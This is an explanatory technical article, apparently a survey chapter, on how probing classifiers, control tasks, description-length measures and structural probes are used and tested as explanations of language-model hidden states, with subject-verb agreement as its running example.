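# Evaluating Probing, Attention Analysis and Decomposition as Explanations of Neural Language Models

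## Background: hidden states, the methods that explain them, and what makes an explanation good

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. To get from the text to the probabilities, a transformer computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Engineers write the training procedure, but they do not decide what any of these numbers should represent, and nobody can tell what they represent by looking at them.

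Interpretability researchers try to find out how a network reaches its output. Some train small classifiers on hidden states, and some have a second language model describe a hidden state in words. Others plot how strongly the network draws on each earlier word, or break a prediction or a hidden state into parts and name each part. Each method produces an explanation a person can read, but checking whether that explanation is true of the network is harder, because there is usually no independent record of how the network reached its output.

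### From tokens to a score for each next word

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In BERT, a small and much-studied model, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this process as a running sum, known as the residual stream, in which each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. A hidden state is the value of that sum for one token at one layer.

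Two blocks do the adding in each layer. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell, \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention block brings in information from other tokens. It contains several heads that work side by side. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$ from that token's hidden state, and a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$ from the hidden state of every token up to and including $i$. It multiplies the query with each key, and a function named softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

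$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and the matrix $W_O$ brings the result back to the size of a hidden state. The numbers $a_{ij}$ are the attention weights.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each token's hidden state separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the model's neurons. Because the MLP block handles each token separately, one token can affect another's hidden state only through attention.

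After the last layer $L$, the model takes the hidden state of the last token and multiplies it with a vector $u_w$ for each word $w$ in its vocabulary. The product is that word's score, or logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the last hidden state is a sum, every logit is a sum as well:

$$\mathrm{logit}(w) = u_w \cdot h_L = u_w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} u_w \cdot \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} u_w \cdot \mathrm{MLP}_\ell.$$

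So we can say how much each block added directly to a word's score. This leaves out the block's indirect effect, which comes from changing what all later blocks receive. The formula also omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat that step as a fixed rescaling for any one input.

### "The keys to the cabinet are"

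An English verb in the present tense agrees with the head of its subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the head is "keys", so the verb is "are", even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before it. People make agreement errors in such sentences too. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) traces the observation to Bock and Miller, who found in 1991 that speakers asked to continue "the key to the cabinets" often say "are".

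Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned the sentence into a test for neural networks. Their networks were LSTMs, an older design that takes in words one by one and carries a single state forward, but the test suits any language model. The model receives "The keys to the cabinet" and passes if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". A noun like "cabinet", which comes between subject and verb and has the opposite number, is an agreement attractor. In a transformer the whole contest comes down to one quantity:

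$$\log\frac{p(\text{are})}{p(\text{is})} = (u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}) \cdot h_L.$$

The hidden state $h_L$ in this formula belongs to the last token, "cabinet", so it starts out as the vector of the wrong noun. Information about "keys" can reach it only through attention, perhaps by way of other tokens. According to *Under the Hood* (2018), any model that succeeds has to detect the number of the subject and of the verb, store that information over the words in between, and match the right noun to the right verb.

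A correct answer does not show that a model does all this. The rule "agree with the most recent noun" gives the wrong answer for the sentence, but "agree with the first noun" gives the right one, even though neither is a rule of English. Researchers therefore compare sets of related sentences. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) uses four conditions, in which the subject and attractor are each singular or plural. These conditions can reveal that a model is using the recent-noun rule, but detecting the first-noun rule requires other constructions. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) raises the same concern about current models, whose predictions may depend on narrower patterns than a general agreement rule.

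Suppose a model does prefer "are". The main methods would then yield claims of quite different kinds.

- A probe, a small classifier trained on frozen hidden states, supports the claim that the hidden state at "cabinet" has enough information in it to tell that the subject is plural.
- An attention map, a display of the weights $a_{ij}$, supports the claim that a certain head at "cabinet" puts most of its weight on "keys".
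- An attribution, a score for how much an input word or a model component contributed to an output, supports the claim that "keys" raised the score of "are" and "cabinet" lowered it.
- A sparse feature, one of the few directions into which a sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state, supports the claim that a unit with a label such as "plural subject" is active.

In that last case, people assign the labels by interpreting the directions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) uses "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" and "generate a plural verb", which have different meanings but can all apply to the same sentence.

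None of these claims implies the others. For example, an attention head could put all its weight on "keys" but carry over only the information that the word is related to locks.

### Decodable, used, and combined

A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from hidden states, and it is used if changing its representation changes the model's output in the expected way. A property can be decodable without being used. In the running example, when the model writes "are", the hidden state at "cabinet" very likely still encodes that "cabinet" is singular, and a probe would find this there, but it did not determine the verb.

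Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call an encoding functional if the model relies on it for its predictions, and spurious if a probe can extract the property from it but the model does not rely on it. They argue that a property must be extractable for the model to use it, since later layers cannot draw on information that the hidden state lacks, but that extractability does not guarantee use. The first claim holds for information in principle, but any actual probe has a limited form and limited training data, and may miss something the model does rely on. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) treats "what information is present?" and "what information is used?" as separate questions, where answering one does not answer the other. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers have interpreted high probe accuracy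 in several ways, including as a sign that a representation is good and as a sign merely that a property can be extracted from it.

Philosophers have asked whether an unused encoding should count as a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a pattern of activity represents a property only if, among other conditions, the system uses the information to perform its task. The paper objects that tying representation to a task makes the concept less general, and so less useful for explaining what a system does across many tasks. Most of the experimental literature avoids the dispute by describing information as "decodable" or "used" and leaving "represents" vague.

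Knowing which properties a hidden state encodes does not explain how the model combines them. Suppose that "plural", "singular", "key" and "cabinet" can all be decoded at the last position, and that the model uses each of them for something. We would still not know how it links "plural" to "key", or "key" to the role of subject. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, distinguish semantic interpretation, which identifies what a network represents, from algorithmic interpretation, which identifies the operations it performs on those representations. A complete list of what a hidden state contains would provide only a semantic interpretation.

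Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, sorts the work on syntax into behavioural studies, which look at a model's responses to chosen inputs, probing studies, which decode information from its activations, and interventional studies, which manipulate the activations and observe the effect on behaviour. Only interventional studies directly test whether the model uses the information in its activations.

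### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping the two separate. They imagine a judge who is shown a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation convinces the judge but misdescribes how the program works, it may do more harm than no explanation.

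Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot check faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

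The running example can mislead in this way. An explanation that points at "keys" looks right because readers know from English grammar that "keys" governs the verb. It would look just as good if the model were following the first noun in the sentence, or had learned some habit specific to the word "keys". For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise leaving human-provided correct answers out of faithfulness tests.

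What remains is indirect evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind existing tests:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
2. On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other.

They do not endorse the third, and each is open to doubt. Two programs can sort a list by different procedures and always produce the same result. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly says that researchers currently assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

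Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a critic who looks long enough will always find an input on which it differs from the model. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

### Splitting a hidden state and building one up

Most of the methods assume decomposability, meaning that a hidden state or a prediction splits into parts that are each meaningful on their own. For example, "plural" would be the same part in "keys" as in "senators". In Elhage, Hume and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the parts are features, and the meaning of one feature must not depend on the values of the others. Decomposability is a stronger claim than that a hidden state or a prediction can be written as a sum. Any vector equals infinitely many sums of other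 vectors, and the formula for logits above holds for every transformer, whatever it has learned. The definition of a feature is unsettled, and Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions without committing to any.

The linear representation hypothesis adds a claim about form: concepts are directions in the space of hidden states, and the directions add together. Barez and colleagues write it as

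$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its strength for input $x$. In the strong version this holds for all concepts, in the weak version for some. Decomposability could hold where linearity fails, for instance if a separately meaningful feature lay along a curve.

In superposition, a model encodes more features than its hidden state has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Five features in two dimensions can point to the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Measuring one of them by projection then also picks up about 31 percent of the strength of each neighbour. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and it does little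 harm as long as few features are active at once. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that a model must use superposition if it linearly represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

Superposition is easily confused with polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but so does rotation alone. If two features at right angles to each other are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each feature will activate both neurons, even though two neurons are enough to represent both features without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore calls for separate tests of how feature directions are arranged and whether a decoder can recover the features.

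Compositionality is the assumption that the representation of a whole is built in a regular way from the representations of its parts and their arrangement. A sum of word vectors is a simple counterexample. The vectors for "the keys by the cabinet" and "the cabinet by the keys" have the same sum, since addition ignores order. Decomposability holds, because each sum splits into five word vectors with fixed meanings. But the first phrase needs "are" and the second needs "is", and no later computation could determine the right verb from the sum alone. Millière makes the same criticism of averaged word vectors in general. Transformers avoid this loss by adding information about position, and other schemes, such as tensor product representations, bind each word to its role before adding.

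The definition needs the word "regular". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) observes that without a theory of what the parts are and how syntax joins them, the principle is empty: one could treat every expression as a single part with a meaning of its own and never violate it. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, add that the usual wording lets any function count, even one that assigns meanings arbitrarily, as with the idiom "kick the bucket". They propose a measure of degree instead:

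$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)}.$$

$Z$ is a set of representations and $W$ is the set of symbol sequences that describe their parts. $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. The numerator is large when the representations are rich. The denominator measures what is left to specify once the symbols are given, which is the rule that turns symbols into vectors and the errors that rule makes. A representation scores high if it is rich and the rule is simple. Word sums have a very simple rule, but their numerator is small because the vectors hold no information about word order. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so the measure has to be estimated. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, takes a more direct approach and measures how closely an explicit composition of inferred parts can approximate a model's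 vectors.

### Ways to test an explanation

The easiest check to run is a random baseline. A researcher applies the method where there is nothing to find, such as random labels (a control task), a network with random weights or randomly chosen directions. The researcher then sees whether the results look as good as the original ones.

Testing an explanation on new data can show that it fits only the examples it was based on. For instance, a probe trained on sentences in which the subject is next to the verb may have learned the number of the nearest noun instead of the subject's. Testing it on "The keys to the cabinet" will reveal this, because the subject is plural but the noun nearest the verb is singular. Barez and colleagues also ask for stability, meaning that a finding should hold when the random seed changes or the input is paraphrased.

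Interventions test use. Let $M$ be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Replace some part $S$ of the model's internal state, leave the rest of the computation to run, and record the effect:

$$s(S, x) = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{run with } S \text{ replaced}).$$

If $S$ carries the subject's number, then replacing it with the corresponding state from "The key to the cabinet" should make the model more likely to predict "is". The replacement may also change other properties, so a large effect might not be due to number alone. If there is no effect, $S$ could still carry number, because the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

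The most demanding comparison is with ground truth, an independently known answer to what a model represents or computes. No such answer is available for a large model processing English text, so researchers build a network by hand or choose a task simple enough to work out in full, such as the nested brackets in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026). They can then show that a method's explanation is wrong. A method that fails on brackets is much harder to trust on anything larger, though one that passes may still fail on English.

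## Probing: training a classifier on hidden states

The review *Probing Classifiers* dates the first probing studies to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. Within a few years, researchers were also probing translation systems and sentence encoders. The method needs only a trained model and labelled examples. High accuracy is harder to interpret, because it may partly reflect what the classifier learned from the labelled examples rather than what the model encodes.

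### The procedure

1. Freeze the language model, so that nothing in the experiment changes its weights.
2. Run the model on a set of sentences and store the hidden state of one chosen token at one layer. If a word consists of several tokens, researchers usually average their hidden states.
3. Label each example with the property, by hand or from an annotated corpus.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the stored hidden state.
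5. Measure its accuracy on held-out examples.

In the running example, the hidden state $h$ comes from "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet", and the label is "plural". "The key to the cabinets" supplies a hidden state with the label "singular". The training set needs all four combinations of singular and plural subject and attractor, so that the last noun's number does not predict the label. A linear probe for two labels is

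$$p(\text{plural} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training determines the vector $w$, which has as many entries as the hidden state $h$, and the single number $b$. The probe predicts "plural" whenever $w \cdot h + b$ is positive, so its prediction depends on only one direction in the space of hidden states.

For more than two labels, the linear probe has one row of weights per label. The common alternative adds a hidden layer of its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare the two forms:

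$$\text{linear: } \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b), \qquad \text{one hidden layer: } \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\, g(W_1 h)\big).$$

The function $g$ sets negative numbers to zero, and the second formula leaves out the constant terms.

A probe's accuracy means little without a point of comparison. If 70 percent of the subjects are singular, a probe that always answers "singular" scores 70 percent. *Probing Classifiers* also recommends an upper reference point, such as the accuracy of a system trained directly on the sentences rather than on frozen hidden states.

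### How a probe can learn the task itself

The main worry about probes is that if a hidden state preserves the whole sentence, a powerful enough classifier can learn to compute from it anything that it could compute from the sentence. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanies Hewitt and Liang's paper, compares this to a network learning to find cats in a camera's pictures, which would not show that the camera knows what a cat is.

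A small calculation shows how. Suppose the hidden state at "cabinet" encodes the subject's number along one direction, as $s = +1$ for plural or $-1$ for singular, and the attractor's number $a$ along another. A researcher then probes for whether the two numbers match. A linear probe fails, because the four combinations form the corners of a square and the matching pairs sit at opposite corners. A probe with two hidden units can compute

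$$g(s + a) + g(-s - a),$$

which is 2 if the numbers match and 0 if they do not. Its accuracy is perfect, but it was the probe that compared the numbers. The model may never have done so.

A linear probe can memorize a label for each common word, because hidden states usually encode the word's identity. The probe will then appear to find a distinction between, say, nouns and adjectives in a hidden state that encodes only the words themselves.

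### Control tasks and probe selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can memorise. They give each word type in the vocabulary a random label from the same set as the real task, and keep that label in every context. "Cabinet" might always count as a verb and "keys" always as an adverb. The language model cannot have learned these assignments in advance, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Words missing from the training data remain at chance, which puts a ceiling on the score. Probe selectivity is the difference between two accuracies:

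$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}.$$

They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers that processes text in both directions. The real task was to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word of a newspaper corpus, with about 40,000 training sentences. For the first layer, Hewitt and Liang report these percentages:

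| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The thousand hidden units add 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was then the usual way to limit a probe, did not reliably help. Smaller hidden layers and penalties on large weights did help, as did less training data on this task.

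In the result that attracted the most notice, a linear part-of-speech probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 percent on its second. Several earlier studies had found the same ordering, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe gains its extra 0.6 points on the first layer because word identity is easier to extract there, closer to the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* notes that the numbers are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it.

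The measure is open to good objections. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, question why memorisation should be penalised, since people also rely partly on memory to know that "cabinet" is a noun. They also note that the control task removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same tag under random labels, so the two tasks differ in more than the presence of linguistic structure. Another problem is that the design suits properties of single words. In the running example, the label belongs to "keys" but the hidden state belongs to "cabinet", so a random label for each last word would test memory of the wrong noun. A fixed random label for each subject noun would be a closer match.

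Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the hidden state encodes the property. That seems too strong, because high selectivity makes it less likely that the probe simply memorised each word's label, but doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

### Description length

Accuracy does not measure how hard it was for the probe to learn the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces it with a number of bits. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. That is almost zero when the probe is confident and right, and one bit when it gives the correct label a 50 percent chance. But Bob does not start with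 a trained probe, so the number of bits must also account for the probe.

Online coding brings it in indirectly. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting point and the training procedure, and divide the examples into blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$. Alice sends the first block at full price, $\log_2 K$ bits for each label if there are $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

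$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \, \sum_{m \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)},$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of examples in the first block, $y_m$ and $h_m$ are the label and the hidden state of example $m$, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probe after training on the first $j-1$ blocks.

We can compare real labels with random ones on 1,000 sentences, each with a singular or plural subject. Each subject noun keeps the same random label wherever it appears. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity every correct label within a block has the same probability.

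| Sentences | Probability of real label | Bits | Probability of random label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 201–500 | 0.90 | 46 | 0.60 | 221 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.95 | 37 | 0.95 | 37 |
| Total | | 215 | | 458 |

Both probes perform equally well in the end, so comparing their final performance would show no difference. The real labels need fewer than half as many bits because the probe learns their pattern early.

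Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo. On the first layer, the description length was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random tags. On the word vectors below that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3 percent against 93.7), but their description length was still longer (302 kilobits against 173). When they varied the probe's size and depth over ten settings, accuracy on these word vectors was higher for the random tags in eight settings, but description length was never shorter for the random tags.

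Description length favors ELMo's first layer, whereas selectivity favors the second. The second layer needed 115 kilobits for the real tags, more than the first. A probe can use word identity to shorten the code without penalty, but selectivity falls when word identity is easy to use. Neither ranking shows which layer the model relies on for parts of speech.

A second method, variational coding, includes the probe's weights in the code length. Alice sends the weights along with the labels, and weights that need less precision take fewer bits. Training the probe to minimize the total number of bits removes unneeded neurons. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the probe on ELMo's first layer kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags but 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two codes gave consistent results in Voita and Titov's experiments. *Enhancing Understanding of Language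 Models with Varied Explanations* describes online coding as the tighter estimate, citing earlier work on images that found variational codes much longer than necessary.

### Untrained encoders

Another baseline keeps the real labels but randomises the model's weights. If a probe does just as well on this network, which has learned nothing from context, its success on the trained network cannot be due to what that network learned.

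Probes can tag parts of speech about as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an LSTM with random weights. A linear probe on the result tagged 96.3 percent of words correctly, against 96.6 for ELMo's trained second layer, and a probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on the untrained network (97.1 against 97.0). Accuracy alone therefore gives little evidence that the second layer had learned anything about parts of speech. The linear probe's selectivity differed more, at 20.6 on the random network and 31.4 on the trained layer.

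Random weights do so well because mixing the vectors of neighbouring words, even haphazardly, leaves traces of those words for a probe to find. In Voita and Titov's experiments, a probe that named the grammatical relation between two words reached 80.9 percent accuracy on the word vectors alone, 90.3 percent with random weights in ELMo's layers above them, and 94.0 percent on the trained first layer. The corresponding codelengths were 175, 106 and 74 kilobits. Most of the improvement over word vectors therefore came from adding context, without training the layers that add it. The random model kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so comparing it with the trained model measures only the effect of training the layers above them.

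### Can a hidden state hold more than the sentence?

Pimentel and colleagues object to the whole enterprise on theoretical grounds. They take probing to be an attempt to measure mutual information, the amount by which knowing a hidden state $R$ reduces uncertainty about a property $T$:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before the hidden state is known, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The last term, $H_q(T \mid R)$, is the probe's average loss in bits per label. If subjects are equally often singular and plural, $H(T)$ is one bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits per label therefore shows that the hidden state holds at least 0.8 bits of information about number, and a better probe with a loss of 0.1 bits raises this lower bound to 0.9. On this view, one should always choose the best-performing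 probe, however complex, and there is no difference between learning the task and finding the information.

The next step undermines the measurement itself. A computation cannot add information about $T$ that its input lacked. And if no two sentences produce the same sequence of hidden states, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them, so nothing has been lost either. For a sentence $S$ it follows that

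$$I(T; \mathrm{BERT}(S)) = I(T; S).$$

BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, so a perfect probe would reveal facts about English but none about BERT. The proof of this ignores rounding and assumes only that different sentences never produce the same hidden states, which would normally also be true of a network with random weights.

Their experiments make the practical problem visible. They define the gain of a hidden state over a simpler version $c(R)$ of it as

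$$G = I(T; R) - I(T; c(R)),$$

where $c$ discards the context and keeps only a vector for the word. In theory the gain cannot be negative. For parts of speech in eleven languages, the estimated gain over ordinary word vectors was positive in only five, and in English it was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the total uncertainty. For grammatical relations the largest gain was 12 percent. The negative estimates arose because the probes, trained on limited data, could not extract everything that was there. An experiment designed to measure information was therefore partly measuring how hard the information was to get at.

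*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the error in an estimated gain is the difference between how badly the two probes fit, so the error is small when both fit about equally well. *Probing Classifiers* reports that the same paper found the gain criterion almost equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, in theory and in practice.

The best reply to the objection is that what matters is whether later layers can use the information in a hidden state, not how much it contains. An encrypted message holds as much information as the plain text, but a reader without the key can't use it. The later layers of a transformer are also limited in what they can use, because they begin by multiplying the hidden state by fixed matrices and only so many layers remain. They can use grammatical number only if it is available in a suitable form. Pimentel and colleagues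 accept this and end by asking for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Description length is one candidate, since two hidden states with equal information can have very different codelengths. However, it measures ease for the chosen probe and its training procedure, which may differ from ease for the next layer.

### Simple or complex probes

The choice between a linear probe and a larger one depends on what the researcher wants to learn. A researcher should use the strongest probe available to measure how much information could be recovered, for instance when checking whether hidden states leak private information. A strong probe is poorly suited to finding out how the model has arranged the information, because the probe can do the arranging itself. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an arbitrary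 algorithm.

Simple probes may miss some information, however. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to predict which word each word depends on. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0 percent, and a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent. They conclude that the bilinear probe cannot extract some information about syntax. Their control task makes this less certain. When each word type followed a random rule, such as always attaching to the last word of the sentence, the larger probe scored 93.0 percent, slightly higher than on real syntax. Some of its 3.3-point advantage over the bilinear probe could therefore come from its capacity to memorise.

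Hewitt and Liang also compared the probes' mistakes. The larger probe tended to tag "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, but the corpus tags it as singular. They suspect that the probe detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and combined them itself. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the more accurate probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so preferring the simpler one will mislead more often. Neither side tested what ELMo does with such names, so the example doesn't settle the disagreement.

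A study can avoid choosing a single probe size by reporting accuracy over a range of sizes, as later work by Pimentel and others recommends. The property is easy to extract if a linear probe is already highly accurate and larger probes hardly improve on it. If accuracy rises only with larger probes, this suggests that the probe may be computing the property itself.

### What neighbouring words give away

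Even a simple probe on a single hidden state may succeed without using syntax, because the state also carries information about nearby words. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained small probes to identify the words around a token from that token's hidden state alone, with 8,282 possible answers. In BERT's best layers, the probes identified the next word 62.3 percent of the time and the previous word 51.2 percent of the time. Accuracy was 24.2 percent for words two positions away and 14.7 percent for words three positions away, compared with about 6 percent from the word vectors before BERT adds any context.

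In the running example, "keys" is three positions before "cabinet". A probe for number doesn't have to identify that exact word, since any plural noun in the right place would give the same answer. So the probe could learn from its own training labels which nouns are plural and where subjects tend to appear, and answer correctly even if the model hasn't represented "subject" at all.

Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis is that the probe uses only the identity of neighbouring words. They argue that the usual controls cannot reject it. Random labels and plain word vectors contain no useful context, so beating them is no evidence against the hypothesis. Untrained encoders do contain context, but a trained model might beat them simply by storing the neighbouring words in a form the probe can use more easily.

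Restricting the probe does not solve the problem either. If BERT's sixth layer represented grammatical relations directly, its advantage over plain word vectors should be largest when training data are scarce. In the experiment, however, plain word vectors gave better results for naming relations with up to 1,024 training examples, and the sixth layer did better only with more. In ELMo, concatenating each word vector with a copy of itself adds no information, yet it put word vectors ahead of the first layer until about 2,000 examples. Learning speed therefore depends partly on the length of the vector. This could also distort description length, since online coding rewards fast learning.

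These experiments show that high accuracy on ordinary text does not rule out a probe relying on neighbouring words alone, because those words usually predict the structure. They do not show that probes actually do this. Sentences in which position and structure predict different answers make a better test.

### Structural probes

Most probes predict one label at a time. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) look for a whole dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" attaches to "are", "to" attaches to "keys", and "cabinet" attaches to "to". "Keys" is therefore one link from "are" and "cabinet" is three, although "cabinet" is right next to "are" in the sentence.

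The probe is a single matrix $B$ that maps hidden states into a smaller space, where squared distances should match the number of links $d(i,j)$ between words $i$ and $j$:

$$\min_B \sum_{\text{sentences}} \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d(i,j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \Big|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of words in the sentence. To predict a tree for a new sentence, the researcher computes the distance between every pair of words and takes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every word with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of correct links. A second matrix can be used to predict each word's depth, which is its distance from the root of the tree.

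Hewitt and Manning found such matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines, which included ELMo's word vectors mixed by an untrained network. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, gives examples of BERT processing sentences with increasing numbers of plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb stay close together in the transformed space, even when the verb has the wrong form. The trees have errors elsewhere, such as "the" attached to a verb, and the post presents the sentences only as illustrations.

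Larger tests have been less favourable. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and tested them on 80,000 constructed sentences and on ordinary text. Putting adverbs between subject and verb lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, at a distance of only three words. One prepositional phrase was enough to cause wrong trees. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tends to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". The failure was milder in BERT, where every token can draw on words to its right, than in the other two models, where the hidden state at "keys" is computed without access to the verb.

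The probe also made more errors when the attractor had the same number as the subject, as in "the keys to the cabinets". Language models choosing a verb form make fewer errors in this case, because a noun of the same number supports the right answer. Since the probe and the model have difficulty with different sentences, the recovered tree is a doubtful guide to how the model picks "are". Diego-Simón and colleagues consider several possible causes: links between adjacent words dominate the probe's training data, the model may encode syntax in a curved form that no single matrix can recover, or the model may not represent the tree fully.

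The probe recovered links far better than a baseline that uses only the distance between words, so word distance alone does not explain its performance. It also generally did better than the hidden states without the matrix $B$, though this advantage disappeared for very deeply nested links.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, break the score down by grammatical relation in five models, from BERT-base to GPT-J-6B. Links between a passive verb and its auxiliary were among the easiest to recover, and links between a main clause and an adverbial clause were among the hardest. Corpus frequency does not explain the difference, since adverbial clauses are about as common as passive auxiliaries. The usual distance between the linked words and the diversity of the heads (the words the others depend on) predict most of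 the variation. A representation of pure grammatical relations should not depend much on either, so a single average score hides limits on how abstract the recovered syntax is.

They also repeated every analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words, a stricter control than an untrained network. This model was trained on as much text and learned which words tend to occur together, but not their order. None of the results reappeared, which is evidence against explaining what structural probes find by word co-occurrence alone. However, a model trained on normal text also stores each word's position, so this control does not fully rule out Kunz and Kuhlmann's hypothesis.

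### Controls in current work

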